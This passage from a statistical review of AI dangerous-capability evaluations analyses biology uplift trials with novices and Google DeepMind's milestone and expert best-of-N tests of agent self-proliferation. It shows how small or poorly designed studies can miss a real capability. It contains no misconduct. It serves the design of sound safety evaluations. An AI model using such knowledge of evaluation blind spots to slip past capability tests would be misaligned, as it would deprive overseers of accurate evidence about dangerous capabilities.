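Marcus also pointed out that a non-significant result does not rule out uplift. Nor does this result show whether later models provide uplift. OpenAI's participants used GPT-4 without browsing or other tools, whereas the novices in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had several newer models and worked for up to 13 hours. Marcus proposed repeating the study with more experts and a single preregistered test, which would have resolved most of the dispute.

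### What the two errors cost

OpenAI doubted that the usual statistical methods suited its purpose. It wrote that many of them are designed to minimize false positives, while in evaluations of model risk "false negatives are potentially much more costly". It intended the evaluation as a tripwire to signal the need for caution and further testing, which would be of little use if it often failed to go off. This is a good argument against the correction OpenAI used.

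Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, say that Bonferroni's method makes sense only when real effects are very rare and false positives are so much worse than false negatives that a power of "only a few percent" is acceptable. A search through thousands of genes might meet these conditions, but OpenAI's study did not, because a language model could quite plausibly help people write more accurate answers, and OpenAI considered a false negative the worse error.

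Greenland and Hofman also reject the opposite advice, never to adjust, which they consider especially misleading in exploratory work. They prefer hierarchical models, which estimate related effects together. In such a model, results on one task would inform the estimates for the others, so the estimate of an unusually large gain on a single task would shrink towards the average.

A simple formula connects the significance level to the costs. Aisbett (2024), in *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels*, gives the expected cost of errors as

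C₀(1 − P)α + C₁Pβ

Here C₀ is the cost of a false alarm, C₁ is the cost of a missed capability, P is the share of models that have the capability, and β is the chance that the study misses it. Lowering α reduces the first term but increases the second.

Suppose that half of all models raise scores by half a standard deviation and the rest have no effect, and that a developer tests each model once with 25 people per arm. The best significance level depends on the relative costs:

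| Relative cost of the errors | Best significance level | Chance of missing a real effect |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm costs 49 times as much | 0.001 | 91% |
| False alarm costs 10 times as much | 0.014 | 66% |
| False alarm costs 3.8 times as much | 0.05 | 45% |
| Equal costs | 0.19 | 19% |
| Missed capability costs 3 times as much | 0.40 | 7% |
| Missed capability costs 10 times as much | 0.66 | 1% |

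In this example, an evaluator who tests at the 0.001 level is treating a false alarm as about 49 times as bad as a missed capability, whereas OpenAI has said that a missed capability is worse. Even an evaluator who tests at the conventional 0.05 level is treating a false alarm as the worse error.

If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 unit and a missed capability as a loss of 10, the expected loss per model is 4.5 units at the 0.001 significance level, 2.3 at the 0.05 level and 0.40 at the level that minimizes it. Skipping the study and putting strong safeguards on every model would give an expected loss of 0.50 units per model, so a study this small is barely worth running when the losses are this unequal. A study with 100 people per arm would be much more useful, because at its best significance level, 0.13, it would miss fewer than 1% of real effects and reduce the expected loss to about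 0.1 units.

Aisbett warns that these numbers are sensitive to the assumptions. If only one model in ten gave any uplift, the best level for the smaller study would fall from 0.66 to 0.20, even if missing a capability were ten times as bad as a false alarm. Nobody knows the true harm from each error or the share of models that are dangerous, so evaluators cannot use the formula to find one correct level, but they can use it to see how heavily their chosen level implies they weigh one error against the other.

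*Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests* (Mudge, Baker and colleagues, 2012) recommends choosing the level this way, after deciding how large an effect would matter. The paper points out that a fixed 0.05 level could reward industries for running environmental impact studies too small to detect anything but extreme damage. An AI developer that wants to release a model has a similar incentive, since a small study with many outcomes and a Bonferroni correction will rarely detect uplift.

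### The price of too many alarms

Dropping the correction altogether would create the opposite problem, too many false alarms. Suppose a developer evaluated 20 harmless models, ran 50 independent tests on each at the 0.05 level and treated any significant result as an alarm. About 18 of the 20 models would set off an alarm, compared with about one if the developer ran a single planned test on each. If the test outcomes were related, fewer models would set off an alarm, but still far more than one.

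Such alarms would lead to needless safeguards and provide almost no evidence that a model was dangerous. If half of all models were dangerous and every dangerous one set off an alarm, an alarm would raise the probability that a model was dangerous only from 50% to 52%. Developers would soon have reason to ignore the results.

A single planned test at a lenient level is a better way to avoid missing a dangerous capability. At the 0.19 level, which is best when the two errors are equally bad, about four of the 20 harmless models would set off an alarm. The developer could then run a larger study on any model that did. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) also favor lenient corrections and advise evaluators to report both raw and corrected p-values.

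Some evaluators still use strict rules. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for simulated chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Uplift counted as material only if at least one metric improved significantly after a Bonferroni correction and by at least 10% of its range. The same metric had to meet both conditions in two comparisons, one for plans that participants wrote from scratch with the model and one for existing plans that they revised with it. Only the radiological results met these criteria.

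Gupta and colleagues set these criteria in advance, which protects their study from the kind of dispute that followed OpenAI's. Requiring a minimum effect size also prevents alarm over a trivial difference in a large study. But every added condition makes a missed capability more likely. If the two comparisons were independent and each had a 55% chance of detecting a real effect, both would detect it only about 30% of the time. On OpenAI's scale from 1 to 10, 10% of the range is 0.9 points, so the experts' gain of 0.88 would have fallen just short even if it had been statistically significant.

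## The 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices: low success rates and analyses added afterwards

OpenAI's study had 25 people in each arm, a written test and no primary outcome named in advance. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran a trial in a real laboratory, with about 76 people per arm and a single preregistered primary outcome. But so few participants succeeded in either arm that the main comparison depended on only nine successes.

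For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet together with language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks. They received no protocols, and their only instruction was in safety and a short course on using language models. Three of the tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and production of a harmless virus) formed a core sequence that modeled making a virus from its genetic code. The primary outcome was success at all three.

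The participants knew which arm they were in, but the analysts and the staff who assessed the samples did not. Only two coordinators, who collected the samples, knew the assignments.

Four of the 77 participants with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Hong and colleagues' one-sided Fisher's exact test gave a p-value of 0.759. If chance alone had split the nine successful participants between the two arms, at least four would have landed in the model arm 76% of the time. The risk ratio (the success rate with models divided by the rate without) was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6.

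### How the trial lost its power

The researchers used pilot simulations to choose the sample size. They assumed that 18.8% of participants would complete the core sequence without models and 40.4% with them. With 75 people per arm, the trial would have 90% power to detect that difference. The table compares their assumptions with the results.

| Task | Assumed, internet | Assumed, models | Observed, internet | Observed, models |
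|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The planners' estimate of success without models was nearly right for cell culture but more than three times the actual rate for each of the other two tasks. The result was a floor effect, in which a test is so hard that almost everyone fails and a real difference between groups has little room to appear. With five successes in the internet arm, a significant result would have required 13 in the model arm, or 2.6 times the internet arm's rate.

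Forecasters also overestimated the success rates. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters to predict the results. Their median forecasts were 12% without models and 27% with them. The 17 virologists were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%. If the overall median forecasts had been right, the planned test would still have had about 75% power.

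Hong and colleagues recalculated the power afterwards, using the internet arm's actual success rate of 6.6%. They got 36% for an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's.) Those odds ratios correspond to success rates of about 12% and 17% with models. A direct calculation for the exact test they used on the primary outcome gives lower power, about 25% and 60%.

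Power calculations made after a study can be circular. If they use the effect the study observed, the result depends only on the p-value, and a clearly non-significant result always gives low power. Hong and colleagues avoided this by choosing the odds ratios themselves and taking only the base rate from the data. But that base rate comes from five successes, and its 95% interval runs from 2.8% to 14.5%. For an odds ratio of 3, the planned test would have about 40% power at the bottom of that range and nearly 90% at the top. After a study, the confidence interval for the effect is a better guide to which effects remain possible.

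### Changes made before unblinding

Active Site preregistered the trial before participants began work. It registered the detailed statistical analysis plan after they had started but before unblinding, when analysts learn who was in which arm. The delay did little harm, since blinded analysts cannot choose a method because it favors one arm, although they can see how many people have succeeded overall.

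The preregistration specified a z-test, which is unreliable with so few successes, so the later plan replaced it with Fisher's exact test. This was the right decision, and it did not affect the conclusion, because a one-sided test for improvement cannot give a significant result when the model arm did worse.

The team also relaxed several criteria. On the second day, it added an easier pipetting standard that let participants move on to later tasks. Before anyone submitted cloning samples, it reduced the amount of DNA required. After the study ended but before unblinding, it lowered the virus production threshold to a fifth of its original level, on the grounds that participants had received too little material to reach the original threshold.

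The change to the success criterion for virus production deserves the most scrutiny because that task was part of the primary outcome. Blinding kept the team from choosing a criterion that favored one arm, but counting two or three more people as successes could still have changed the ratio a great deal. Hong and colleagues report results only for the looser criterion. Publishing the counts under both would have shown whether the change affected the result. A looser criterion can only add successes, so the change probably made the floor effect less severe.

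### Two p-values for cell culture

The clearest sign of uplift was in cell culture. In the full sample, 53 of 77 participants succeeded with models and 42 of 76 without (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also ran a per-protocol analysis, which includes only participants who followed the study as planned, here mainly by attending at least 35 sessions. Among those 128, 51 of 64 succeeded with models and 40 of 64 without (p = 0.025).

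The full-sample result should take priority over the per-protocol result. Random assignment makes the two arms comparable at the start, but different kinds of people may drop out of each. If weaker participants became frustrated with the models and left, for example, those who stayed would make the models look more helpful. This trial shows little sign of that. The per-protocol analysis excluded 13 people from the model arm and 12 from the internet arm, including two from each arm who had succeeded at cell culture. Removing mostly failures from both arms widened the gap from 14 percentage points to 17.

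The plan had named the per-protocol comparison as a supporting analysis, and a committee that did not know which arm each participant was in decided whom to include, so nobody invented the comparison to get a significant result. The two p-values are also closer than they look, because one more success in the model arm would have lowered the full-sample value to about 0.04.

Both results are suggestive at best. Hong and colleagues tested four individual tasks as secondary outcomes and did not correct for multiple comparisons because they considered each task a distinct skill. Neither analysis reached the p-value of 0.0125 or less that a Bonferroni correction for four tests would require. Participants with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average (p = 0.02), but that comparison uses the same people and the same task, so it adds little independent evidence. The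 paper's discussion claims that access to models "did improve cell culture performance", which is a stronger conclusion than the full-sample test supports.

### The pooled estimate

After seeing how few people had completed the core sequence, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. This post hoc analysis used 279 successes instead of nine. A Bayesian model combines the data with a prior, which describes how plausible different values were beforehand. It produces a credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model and the prior are right.

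The model was hierarchical, so the estimate for each task moved partway towards the average effect across tasks. It also allowed for differences in skill between participants, which was necessary because people who succeeded at one task were more likely to succeed at the others. If success at each of the three core tasks had been independent, only one or two people in each arm would have completed them all.

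The Bayesian model estimated that access to language models multiplied the success rate on a typical laboratory task of this kind by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of any improvement. For the core sequence, the raw ratio was 0.79, but the model's estimate was 1.32. The estimate was above 1 because participants with language models did better at four of the five tasks, and the Bayesian model used results from those tasks to estimate the effect on the rest.

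That assumption is reasonable but hard to check with five tasks. Hong and colleagues compared four versions of the model by how well each predicted held-out data. The version they chose scored only slightly better than one that did not share information between tasks (−309.0 against −310.8), so the data barely favored pooling. All four versions gave similar overall estimates, so the choice among them mattered little to the overall result. But the analysis came after unblinding and its interval includes the possibility of no effect, so the estimate of 1.42 is more useful for planning the next trial than as evidence that uplift occurred.

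That distinction is easy to miss in Active Site's summary for a general audience, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* It reports the primary outcome and then gives a best estimate of uplift between 0.69 and 2.4 times, which matches the Bayesian interval for the core sequence. The interval from the raw counts is much wider, from 0.24 to 2.62.

### Counting partial progress

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks, all except pipetting, into smaller steps and recorded how far each participant got. The group with access to models was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. They used an ordinal regression, which ranks participants by the furthest step they reached, to estimate the effect of model access on the odds of getting further. The probability of a positive effect ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

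Measuring partial progress is a sensible response to a floor effect because it distinguishes people who nearly finished from people who never started. But the 22 results are not independent, so 21 out of 22 is much weaker evidence than it looks. The same people attempted every task, and everyone who reached a late step had passed the earlier ones, so a lead at the start of a task tends to persist. Marcus's coin-flip comparison for OpenAI's study had the same flaw. The tally also depends on how one divides the tasks, and Active Site reports 16 out of 17 in its summary.

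The preregistration included one intermediate milestone for each task. The model arm was ahead on this milestone in three of the four tasks, with p-values from 0.08 to 0.31, and slightly behind in virus production.

Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the transcripts and laboratory notebooks of the model arm and found a problem with one of the cloning steps. Of the 60 participants who had requested materials, the trial counted 56 as having requested the correct ones, but many of them had requested several items, only some of which were right. In their last attempt, 33 participants used the right materials, 29 of those also used the right method, and 12 succeeded.

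The original count therefore overstated progress at this step. But Rodriguez and colleagues recoded only the model arm, so their figures do not show whether its lead over the internet arm would shrink if both arms were recoded.

They also change the likely explanation for the failures. If 56 people had the right plan and 12 succeeded, a lack of manual skill looks like the main obstacle. If only 29 had the right plan, up to 41% of them succeeded, and bad advice from the models was a large part of the problem. The 41% figure is post hoc, and those 29 people may have been more capable to begin with.

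### What the trial can rule out

The primary result firmly supports the conclusion that absolute success rates were low. Four successes out of 77 give a 95% interval of 2% to 13%, far below both the median forecast of 27% and the planners' assumption of 40%. The interval for the difference between the arms runs from a loss of 9.9 percentage points to a gain of 6.9, which excludes the gain of nearly 22 points that the trial was designed to detect. Neither conclusion depends on a prior or on any analysis done after unblinding.

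The results apply to novices with four hours of training in how to use language models, working for eight weeks with the models of mid-2025. More skilled users might have got more out of the same models. Two fifths of the participants in the model arm never uploaded an image for the models to examine, although neither using the models more nor uploading more images predicted success at cell culture.

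The trial provides much less information about relative uplift. Uplift of a given size should be ruled out with an equivalence test, which treats an effect of at least that size as the hypothesis to reject. Usually only the upper side matters in a safety evaluation, so a doubling can be ruled out if the upper confidence limit for the risk ratio is below 2. The limit in this trial was 2.62, so a doubling can't be ruled out.

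A rough calculation shows how large a trial would have to be. Suppose 6% of people succeed in both arms. The standard error of the logarithm of the risk ratio is about

√(2 × (1 − 0.06)/(0.06 × n))

where n is the number of people per arm. For an 80% chance that a one-sided 95% limit falls below 2, the standard error must be at most ln 2/(1.645 + 0.842), or 0.279. That requires about 400 people per arm, five times as many as the trial had.

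The requirement grows quickly if the models help a little, because the true ratio is then closer to the limit:

| True risk ratio | People per arm to rule out a doubling |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 400 |
| 1.2 | 680 |
| 1.42 (the pooled estimate) | 1,400 |

Raising the base rate of success would reduce the number of participants needed. If 30% of people succeeded in each arm, about 60 per arm would be enough to rule out a doubling. Active Site could raise the rate by allowing more time or choosing easier tasks, but a regulator would learn less about the threat from easier tasks.

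Hong and colleagues make a stronger claim, that their Bayesian estimates exclude a relative uplift above 2.6 times. That figure is the upper end of the interval for a typical task, so it is not a limit for each individual task. The conventional intervals extend to 3.3 for virus production and 4.4 for RNA quantification.

The upper limit also depends on the prior. A simplified calculation using only the nine successes in the core sequence shows how much it can vary. With no prior, a normal approximation gives an upper limit of about 2.8. An analyst who expected no effect, and was 95% sure that the ratio was between about 0.4 and 2.7, would get 2.0. An equally confident analyst who started from the forecasters' expectation of a 2.25-fold increase would get 3.3. Hong and colleagues had more data and used what they call weakly informative priors, so their result should be less sensitive to the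 prior than this. However, their sensitivity analysis compared model structures and did not test other priors.

The conventional interval for the core sequence also happens to have an upper limit of 2.62. This interval needs no prior and comes from the preregistered outcome, so it better supports a limit of about 2.6, at least for the whole sequence. A ratio that high remains possible largely because the true success rate without models could be well below 6.6%.

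### Larger gains on computer-based tasks

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices answered questions and wrote code instead of handling samples, and the gain was much larger. After adjustment for differences among participants and questions, accuracy rose from about 5% without models to over 17% with them. The "4.16× more accurate" in the abstract is an odds ratio; accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. The gap between the two measures is small when success is rare and grows as it becomes more common. From a base rate of 50%, the same odds ratio would raise accuracy to 81%, only 1.6 times as high.

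The 95% interval for the odds ratio was 2.63 to 6.87. At a base rate of 5%, this corresponds to accuracy 2.4 to 5.3 times as high, a range that barely overlaps with the laboratory trial's interval for the core sequence. Both studies had low success rates without models, but the computer-based study's estimate was more precise because each of its written-task participants answered many questions.

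But it had only 57 participants. Ten people without a science background did all the written tasks, alternating between working with models and without them. Another 47 with programming experience typically did one longer task each, either with a model or without one. Collecting many answers from the same ten people gives a good estimate of how those ten perform, but a weaker one of how other novices would do.

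The researchers stopped collecting data early for one of the eight benchmarks because participants had found the questions online. Since they stopped for that reason and the people collecting the data had not seen the results, this was not the harmful kind of optional stopping.

On another benchmark, participants without models scored slightly higher than those with them (0.58 against 0.53). The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, which they think removed much of the advantage of having a model. This suggests that some of the uplift elsewhere came from help with finding information, which was only part of what the laboratory participants had to do.

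### Repeating the trial with newer models

Laboratory trials take so long that their results describe older models. Luca Righetti, a senior author on the trial, wrote in a post for METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. He proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the faster benchmarks that developers run on each new model. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model to a trial would be cheap.

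Active Site has said it intends to repeat the study. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that newer models could produce more uplift, because the 2026 models they tested no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. The forecasters were more cautious, and after learning the 2025 results, their median prediction was that 7% of the model arm would complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat.

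A repeat with the same number of people would probably detect a large change. If success rose from 5% without models to 25% with them, the trial would have about a 95% chance of finding a significant difference. If success doubled from 6% to 12%, the trial would miss the difference about three times in four.

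## Google DeepMind's milestone tests: what ten failures out of ten can show

The laboratory trial had only nine successes, but many tests of AI agents have none. A lack of successes doesn't prove that a model lacks the capability, though a developer may be tempted to read it that way. In 2024, Google DeepMind reported that two of its models had failed all ten runs at each of the four stages of a task. From those forty failures, it calculated that a model's chance of completing the whole task was below one in 2,700.

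### What zero successes leave open

Suppose a model's true success rate is p and its attempts are independent. The chance that it fails all n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to α, conventionally 0.05, because any higher rate would make a clean sheet even less likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = α gives

p = 1 − α^(1/n)

After ten failures in ten attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on the model's success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. A model that succeeds in a quarter of its attempts would still fail all ten in about 6% of such evaluations.

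When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The bound is therefore roughly 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

| Failures in a row | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

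The shortcut interval from the opening section is useless here because, with no successes, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the warning against this mistake to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, which stressed that seeing no complications does not mean there is no risk. Engineers use the same formula to bound the failure rate of a robot that has never failed, but *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of that field, notes that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator. Repeated runs of one agent on one machine can also be correlated.

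*R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, includes a worked example of how an evaluator could report such a result. The example concerns an AI agent that handles refunds. No refund above the agent's limit went through in 25 forced attempts, but the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval was 13.7%, above the 10% threshold the evaluators had set beforehand. Partly for that reason, the framework labels the claim "Unresolved". Eleven more attempts with no such refund would have brought the upper end below 10%.

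A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit is higher than the one-sided 95% bound in the table. Google DeepMind also used this stricter level, at which ten failures out of ten are consistent with success rates of up to 31%.

### Splitting a task into milestones

Bounding a success rate at 1% takes 299 failures, which is impractical if each attempt takes hours. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a cheaper way. Their milestone method divides a task into stages that the agent must complete in order. The evaluator starts the agent at the beginning of each stage, as if it had already completed the earlier ones, and runs it several times. The starting point comes from a solution that a human wrote. The estimated success rate for the whole task is the product of the rates for the stages:

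P(task) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × P(stage 3, given stages 1 and 2) × …

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) shows why this makes estimates more precise. Suppose a task has four stages and the agent passes each 30% of the time, so it completes the whole task 0.8% of the time. Most attempts at the whole task would end at the first stage and provide no information about the last. If the evaluator instead runs each stage separately, as many times as they would have run the whole task, the variance of the estimate is about 13 times smaller.

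Phuong and colleagues applied the method to self-proliferation, an agent's ability to acquire resources and set up its own infrastructure. One of the tasks, "Implement paper", had four stages. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra, Google's models at the time, each failed all ten unguided runs at every stage.

The one-in-2,700 figure is the upper end of a one-sided 97.5% credible interval. Phuong and colleagues started from a uniform prior for each stage, which treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After ten failures, the expected success rate is 1/12 per stage, or one in 20,736 for all four. The upper bound is higher because it allows for uncertainty about those rates.

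An evaluator who ran only complete attempts would need almost 10,000 consecutive failures to reach a bound of one in 2,700 at the 97.5% level. Forty short runs can replace them only because the method adds strong assumptions, and some of the reduction comes from the prior. The uniform priors alone put the upper bound at 34% with four stages and would put it at 0.8% with ten, so splitting a task into more stages lowers the bound before anyone has tested the agent.

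### Comparing milestone estimates with complete runs

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on ten harmless tasks that models could sometimes complete, which let them compare its estimates with actual success rates. The tasks involved logic puzzles, arithmetic and short programs. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and each stage 100 times, using GPT-4o for some tasks and GPT-3.5 for others.

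They first counted a complete run as successful only if the agent submitted the right answer at every stage and in the right order. The actual rate then fell outside the 97.5% interval of the milestone estimate for only one of the ten tasks. When they counted any run with the right final answer as successful, as a person who cares only about the result would, the actual rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks. The milestone estimate was too low for all ten.

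| Task | Actual success rate | Milestone estimate | Upper limit of the milestone interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Debugging program | 40% | 36% | 45% |
| Scavenger hunt | 79% | 39% | 48% |
| Freon volume | 91% | 56% | 65% |
| Double then double | 96% | 95% | 97% |

The count of seven slightly overstates the problem. The "actual" rates come from 100 runs and have their own sampling error, and two of the seven were less than two percentage points above the upper limit. But several other gaps are far too large to be due to chance, and the errors are all in the same direction.

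The estimates are too low because an agent can often reach the goal by a route the evaluator did not plan, such as doing the stages in another order or skipping one. Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose tasks with a natural sequence, which favored the method. They expect larger errors on realistic work such as debugging a big program, where an agent could sensibly start with any of several faults.

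In a dangerous capability evaluation, an error in this direction leads to missed capabilities. The agent script task is the most worrying example, because the method is meant for tasks where success is rare. The upper limit for this task was 0.3%, but the agent succeeded in 3 out of 100 runs.

The experiment tested only part of Google DeepMind's procedure. Højmark and colleagues started the later stages from the model's own successful runs, whereas Phuong and colleagues used human solutions. Starting from a human's work could cause error in either direction, making the next stage easier because the work is tidy, or harder because the agent would have done it differently.

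### The expert best-of-N method

For cases where the agent makes no progress even with milestones, Phuong and colleagues proposed a method called expert best-of-N. At each step the model generates N possible actions, and software ranks them from most to least probable according to the model. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first action that would advance the task. The further down the list that action is, the more help the model needed.

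If the expert picks the action in position i, the help counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of information. The estimated probability of completing the task without help is the product of 1/(i(i + 1)) over all steps. For example, picks in positions 1, 3 and 2 would give 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6, or one in 144.

The formula underestimates success when the model's most probable action is right, because it still halves the estimate at each step. Højmark and colleagues included a trivial task in which the agent submits 1, doubles it, submits the result, and so on for eight stages. GPT-3.5 completed it 96% of the time, but the expert best-of-N estimate was 0.4%, which is what eight halvings would produce.

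The estimates were too low for all ten tasks and had little relation to the actual rates. For the freon task, the estimate was 0.2% and the actual rate was 91%. Højmark and colleagues used only three guided runs per task, but more runs would not have fixed the formula. They also left out guided runs that failed, which can only have raised the estimates.

No general formula for converting bits to success rates could fix the method either. An evaluator can add trivial steps to the end of an easy task until it has as many total bits as a hard task, while barely changing its success rate. The same number of bits would then have to correspond to two very different success rates. Expert help can still bring out behavior that a model would rarely show alone, so the method may be useful for elicitation even though its probabilities are unreliable.

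### The same forty failures over many attempts

The figure of one in 2,700 is for a single complete trial, but an attacker could run an agent many times. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the "Implement paper" record to find, at 97.5% confidence, how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. The number depends on what is lost when an attempt fails.

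An attempt here means one try at one stage. The forty failures support a risk of at most 1% for up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps every stage it has completed. With full resets, the limit is 166 complete trials, each running from the beginning to the first failure or to completion, so pass@166 is at most 1%.

If all four stages have the same success rate p, the chance of forty failures is (1 − p)⁴⁰. This equals 2.5% when p is about 8.8%, so rates up to about that level could plausibly have produced forty failures. At 8.8%, the chance of passing all four stages in a row is 0.088⁴, or about one in 16,600.

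When failures erase all progress, the agent must pass four stages in a row to succeed. In B attempts, such a run can end at any attempt from the fourth onwards, so the total risk is at most (B − 3) × 0.088⁴, which stays below 1% up to B = 169. This slightly overstates the risk, because a run can begin only when the agent is at the start. A computer search over all plausible combinations of stage rates extended the limit to 185, the largest number possible under the same statistical rule.

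An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, with any number of failures between them, so its chance of finishing depends heavily on how many attempts it gets. If each attempt at a stage has an 8.8% chance of success, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts, 1.2% in eleven and above 99.9% in 169.

Software agents often work between these extremes. A failed action may crash a program but leave finished files intact, and a person directing the agent could save a copy after every stage and restart from there. An evaluator who relies on the figure of 169 would need to explain why an attacker could not restart from saved copies.

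More runs help much less when the agent keeps its progress:

| Clean sheet | Attempts allowed if failures erase all progress | Attempts allowed if progress is kept |
|---|---|---|
| 4 stages, 5 failures each | 15 | 6 |
| 4 stages, 10 failures each | 169 | 10 |
| 4 stages, 20 failures each | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 stages, 40 failures each | 37,061 | 37 |
| 3 stages, 10 failures each | 8 | 4 |
| 6 stages, 10 failures each | 222,455 | 31 |

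Doubling the runs from 10 to 20 per stage roughly halves the plausible success rate at each stage. The number of attempts allowed then rises about 14-fold if each failure resets all progress, because the four stages' rates multiply, but only about doubles if progress is kept.

In the last two rows, going from three stages to six raises the limit with full resets from 8 attempts to 222,455, although the evaluator has run only 30 more tests. The evaluator often chooses where one stage ends and the next begins, and the calculation is valid only if the agent has to pass through every stage.

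### What the calculation assumes

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call their most important condition the transport assumption. Under it, the success rates measured from prepared starting points are at least as high as those the agent would have from any situation it reaches by itself. The forty runs don't test this. An agent that has written its own code for the first stage may know that code better than the version a human prepared, and would then do better at the second stage than the tests suggest.

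The agent must also be unable to skip a stage or take an alternative route, a condition that caused problems for Højmark and colleagues' agents. The limit on each stage's success rate must hold whatever happened in earlier attempts. An agent that learns from its failures, or whose user gives it better instructions after each one, could violate this condition.

Attempts at different stages may share a hidden cause, so the average success rate at each stage doesn't determine how often the agent completes the whole task. Suppose the agent adopts a good plan in 8.8% of its series of attempts and then passes every stage, but passes none in the rest. Each stage has a success rate of 8.8%, and forty separate tests still have a 2.5% chance of all failing. But the agent also completes the whole task 8.8% of the time, or about once in 11. In that case, splitting the task into stages would have given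 the evaluator no advantage over forty complete runs.

The real dependence between stages is probably weaker than this, but the range from one in 11 to one in 16,600 comes entirely from assumptions about how successes at different stages are related. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues present their result as a conditional calculation, not a finding about the Gemini models. They do not compare it with the original bound of one in 2,700 because that bound is a Bayesian statement about a single trial, while theirs limits how often a testing procedure would go wrong.

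### A one-sided test for absence

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) describes a test for evaluators who want to claim that a capability is absent. The evaluator chooses a threshold p₀ and starts by assuming that the model's success rate is at least p₀. The evaluator concludes that the rate is below p₀ only if the observed successes are too few to be plausible under this assumption.

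This reverses the earlier example of 20 attempts, where the evaluator assumed a success rate of 5% and looked for evidence that it was higher. The significance level limited false alarms in that example, but in the test for absence it limits the chance of missing a capability, and an evaluator who runs too few attempts cannot claim that the model is safe. Vaccaro and colleagues want uplift studies to have at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety, which limits the chance of missing such an effect to 5%.

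With only 20 attempts, the test can never establish a rate below 5%, because even a clean sheet leaves rates up to 13.9% open. A clean sheet must contain at least 59 attempts. But demanding no successes at all is harsh on a model that is safe by the developer's own standard. If the true rate is 1%, such a model has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 attempts without a success. Allowing a few successes in a longer test solves this problem:

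| Successes allowed | Attempts needed to show a rate below 5% | Chance that a model with a 1% rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% |

The evaluator has to choose the row before testing. Someone who planned 59 attempts, saw one success and then extended the test to 93 would be using optional stopping, and the chance of wrongly declaring the capability absent would rise above 5%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also give a sequential version of the test that allows early stopping.

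They extend the method to several capabilities at once. Here the Bonferroni correction makes the evaluator more cautious, whereas in OpenAI's study it made uplift harder to detect. Suppose a developer tests for ten capabilities, and the model is exactly at the 5% limit for all of them. With 59 attempts per capability and no correction, there is about a 40% chance that at least one test wrongly shows a capability to be absent. The correction keeps that chance below 5% by requiring 104 attempts without a success for each capability.

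Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and judged that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings had too little statistical power at the thresholds their policy claims implied. Few developers state a numerical threshold, so which evaluations fall short depends partly on how one translates a policy into a number. That choice hardly matters for very small samples, because ten runs without a success cannot show that the success rate is below 25%, and no published policy is likely to accept a one-in-four chance that a model completes a dangerous task.

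### When a clean sheet is strong evidence

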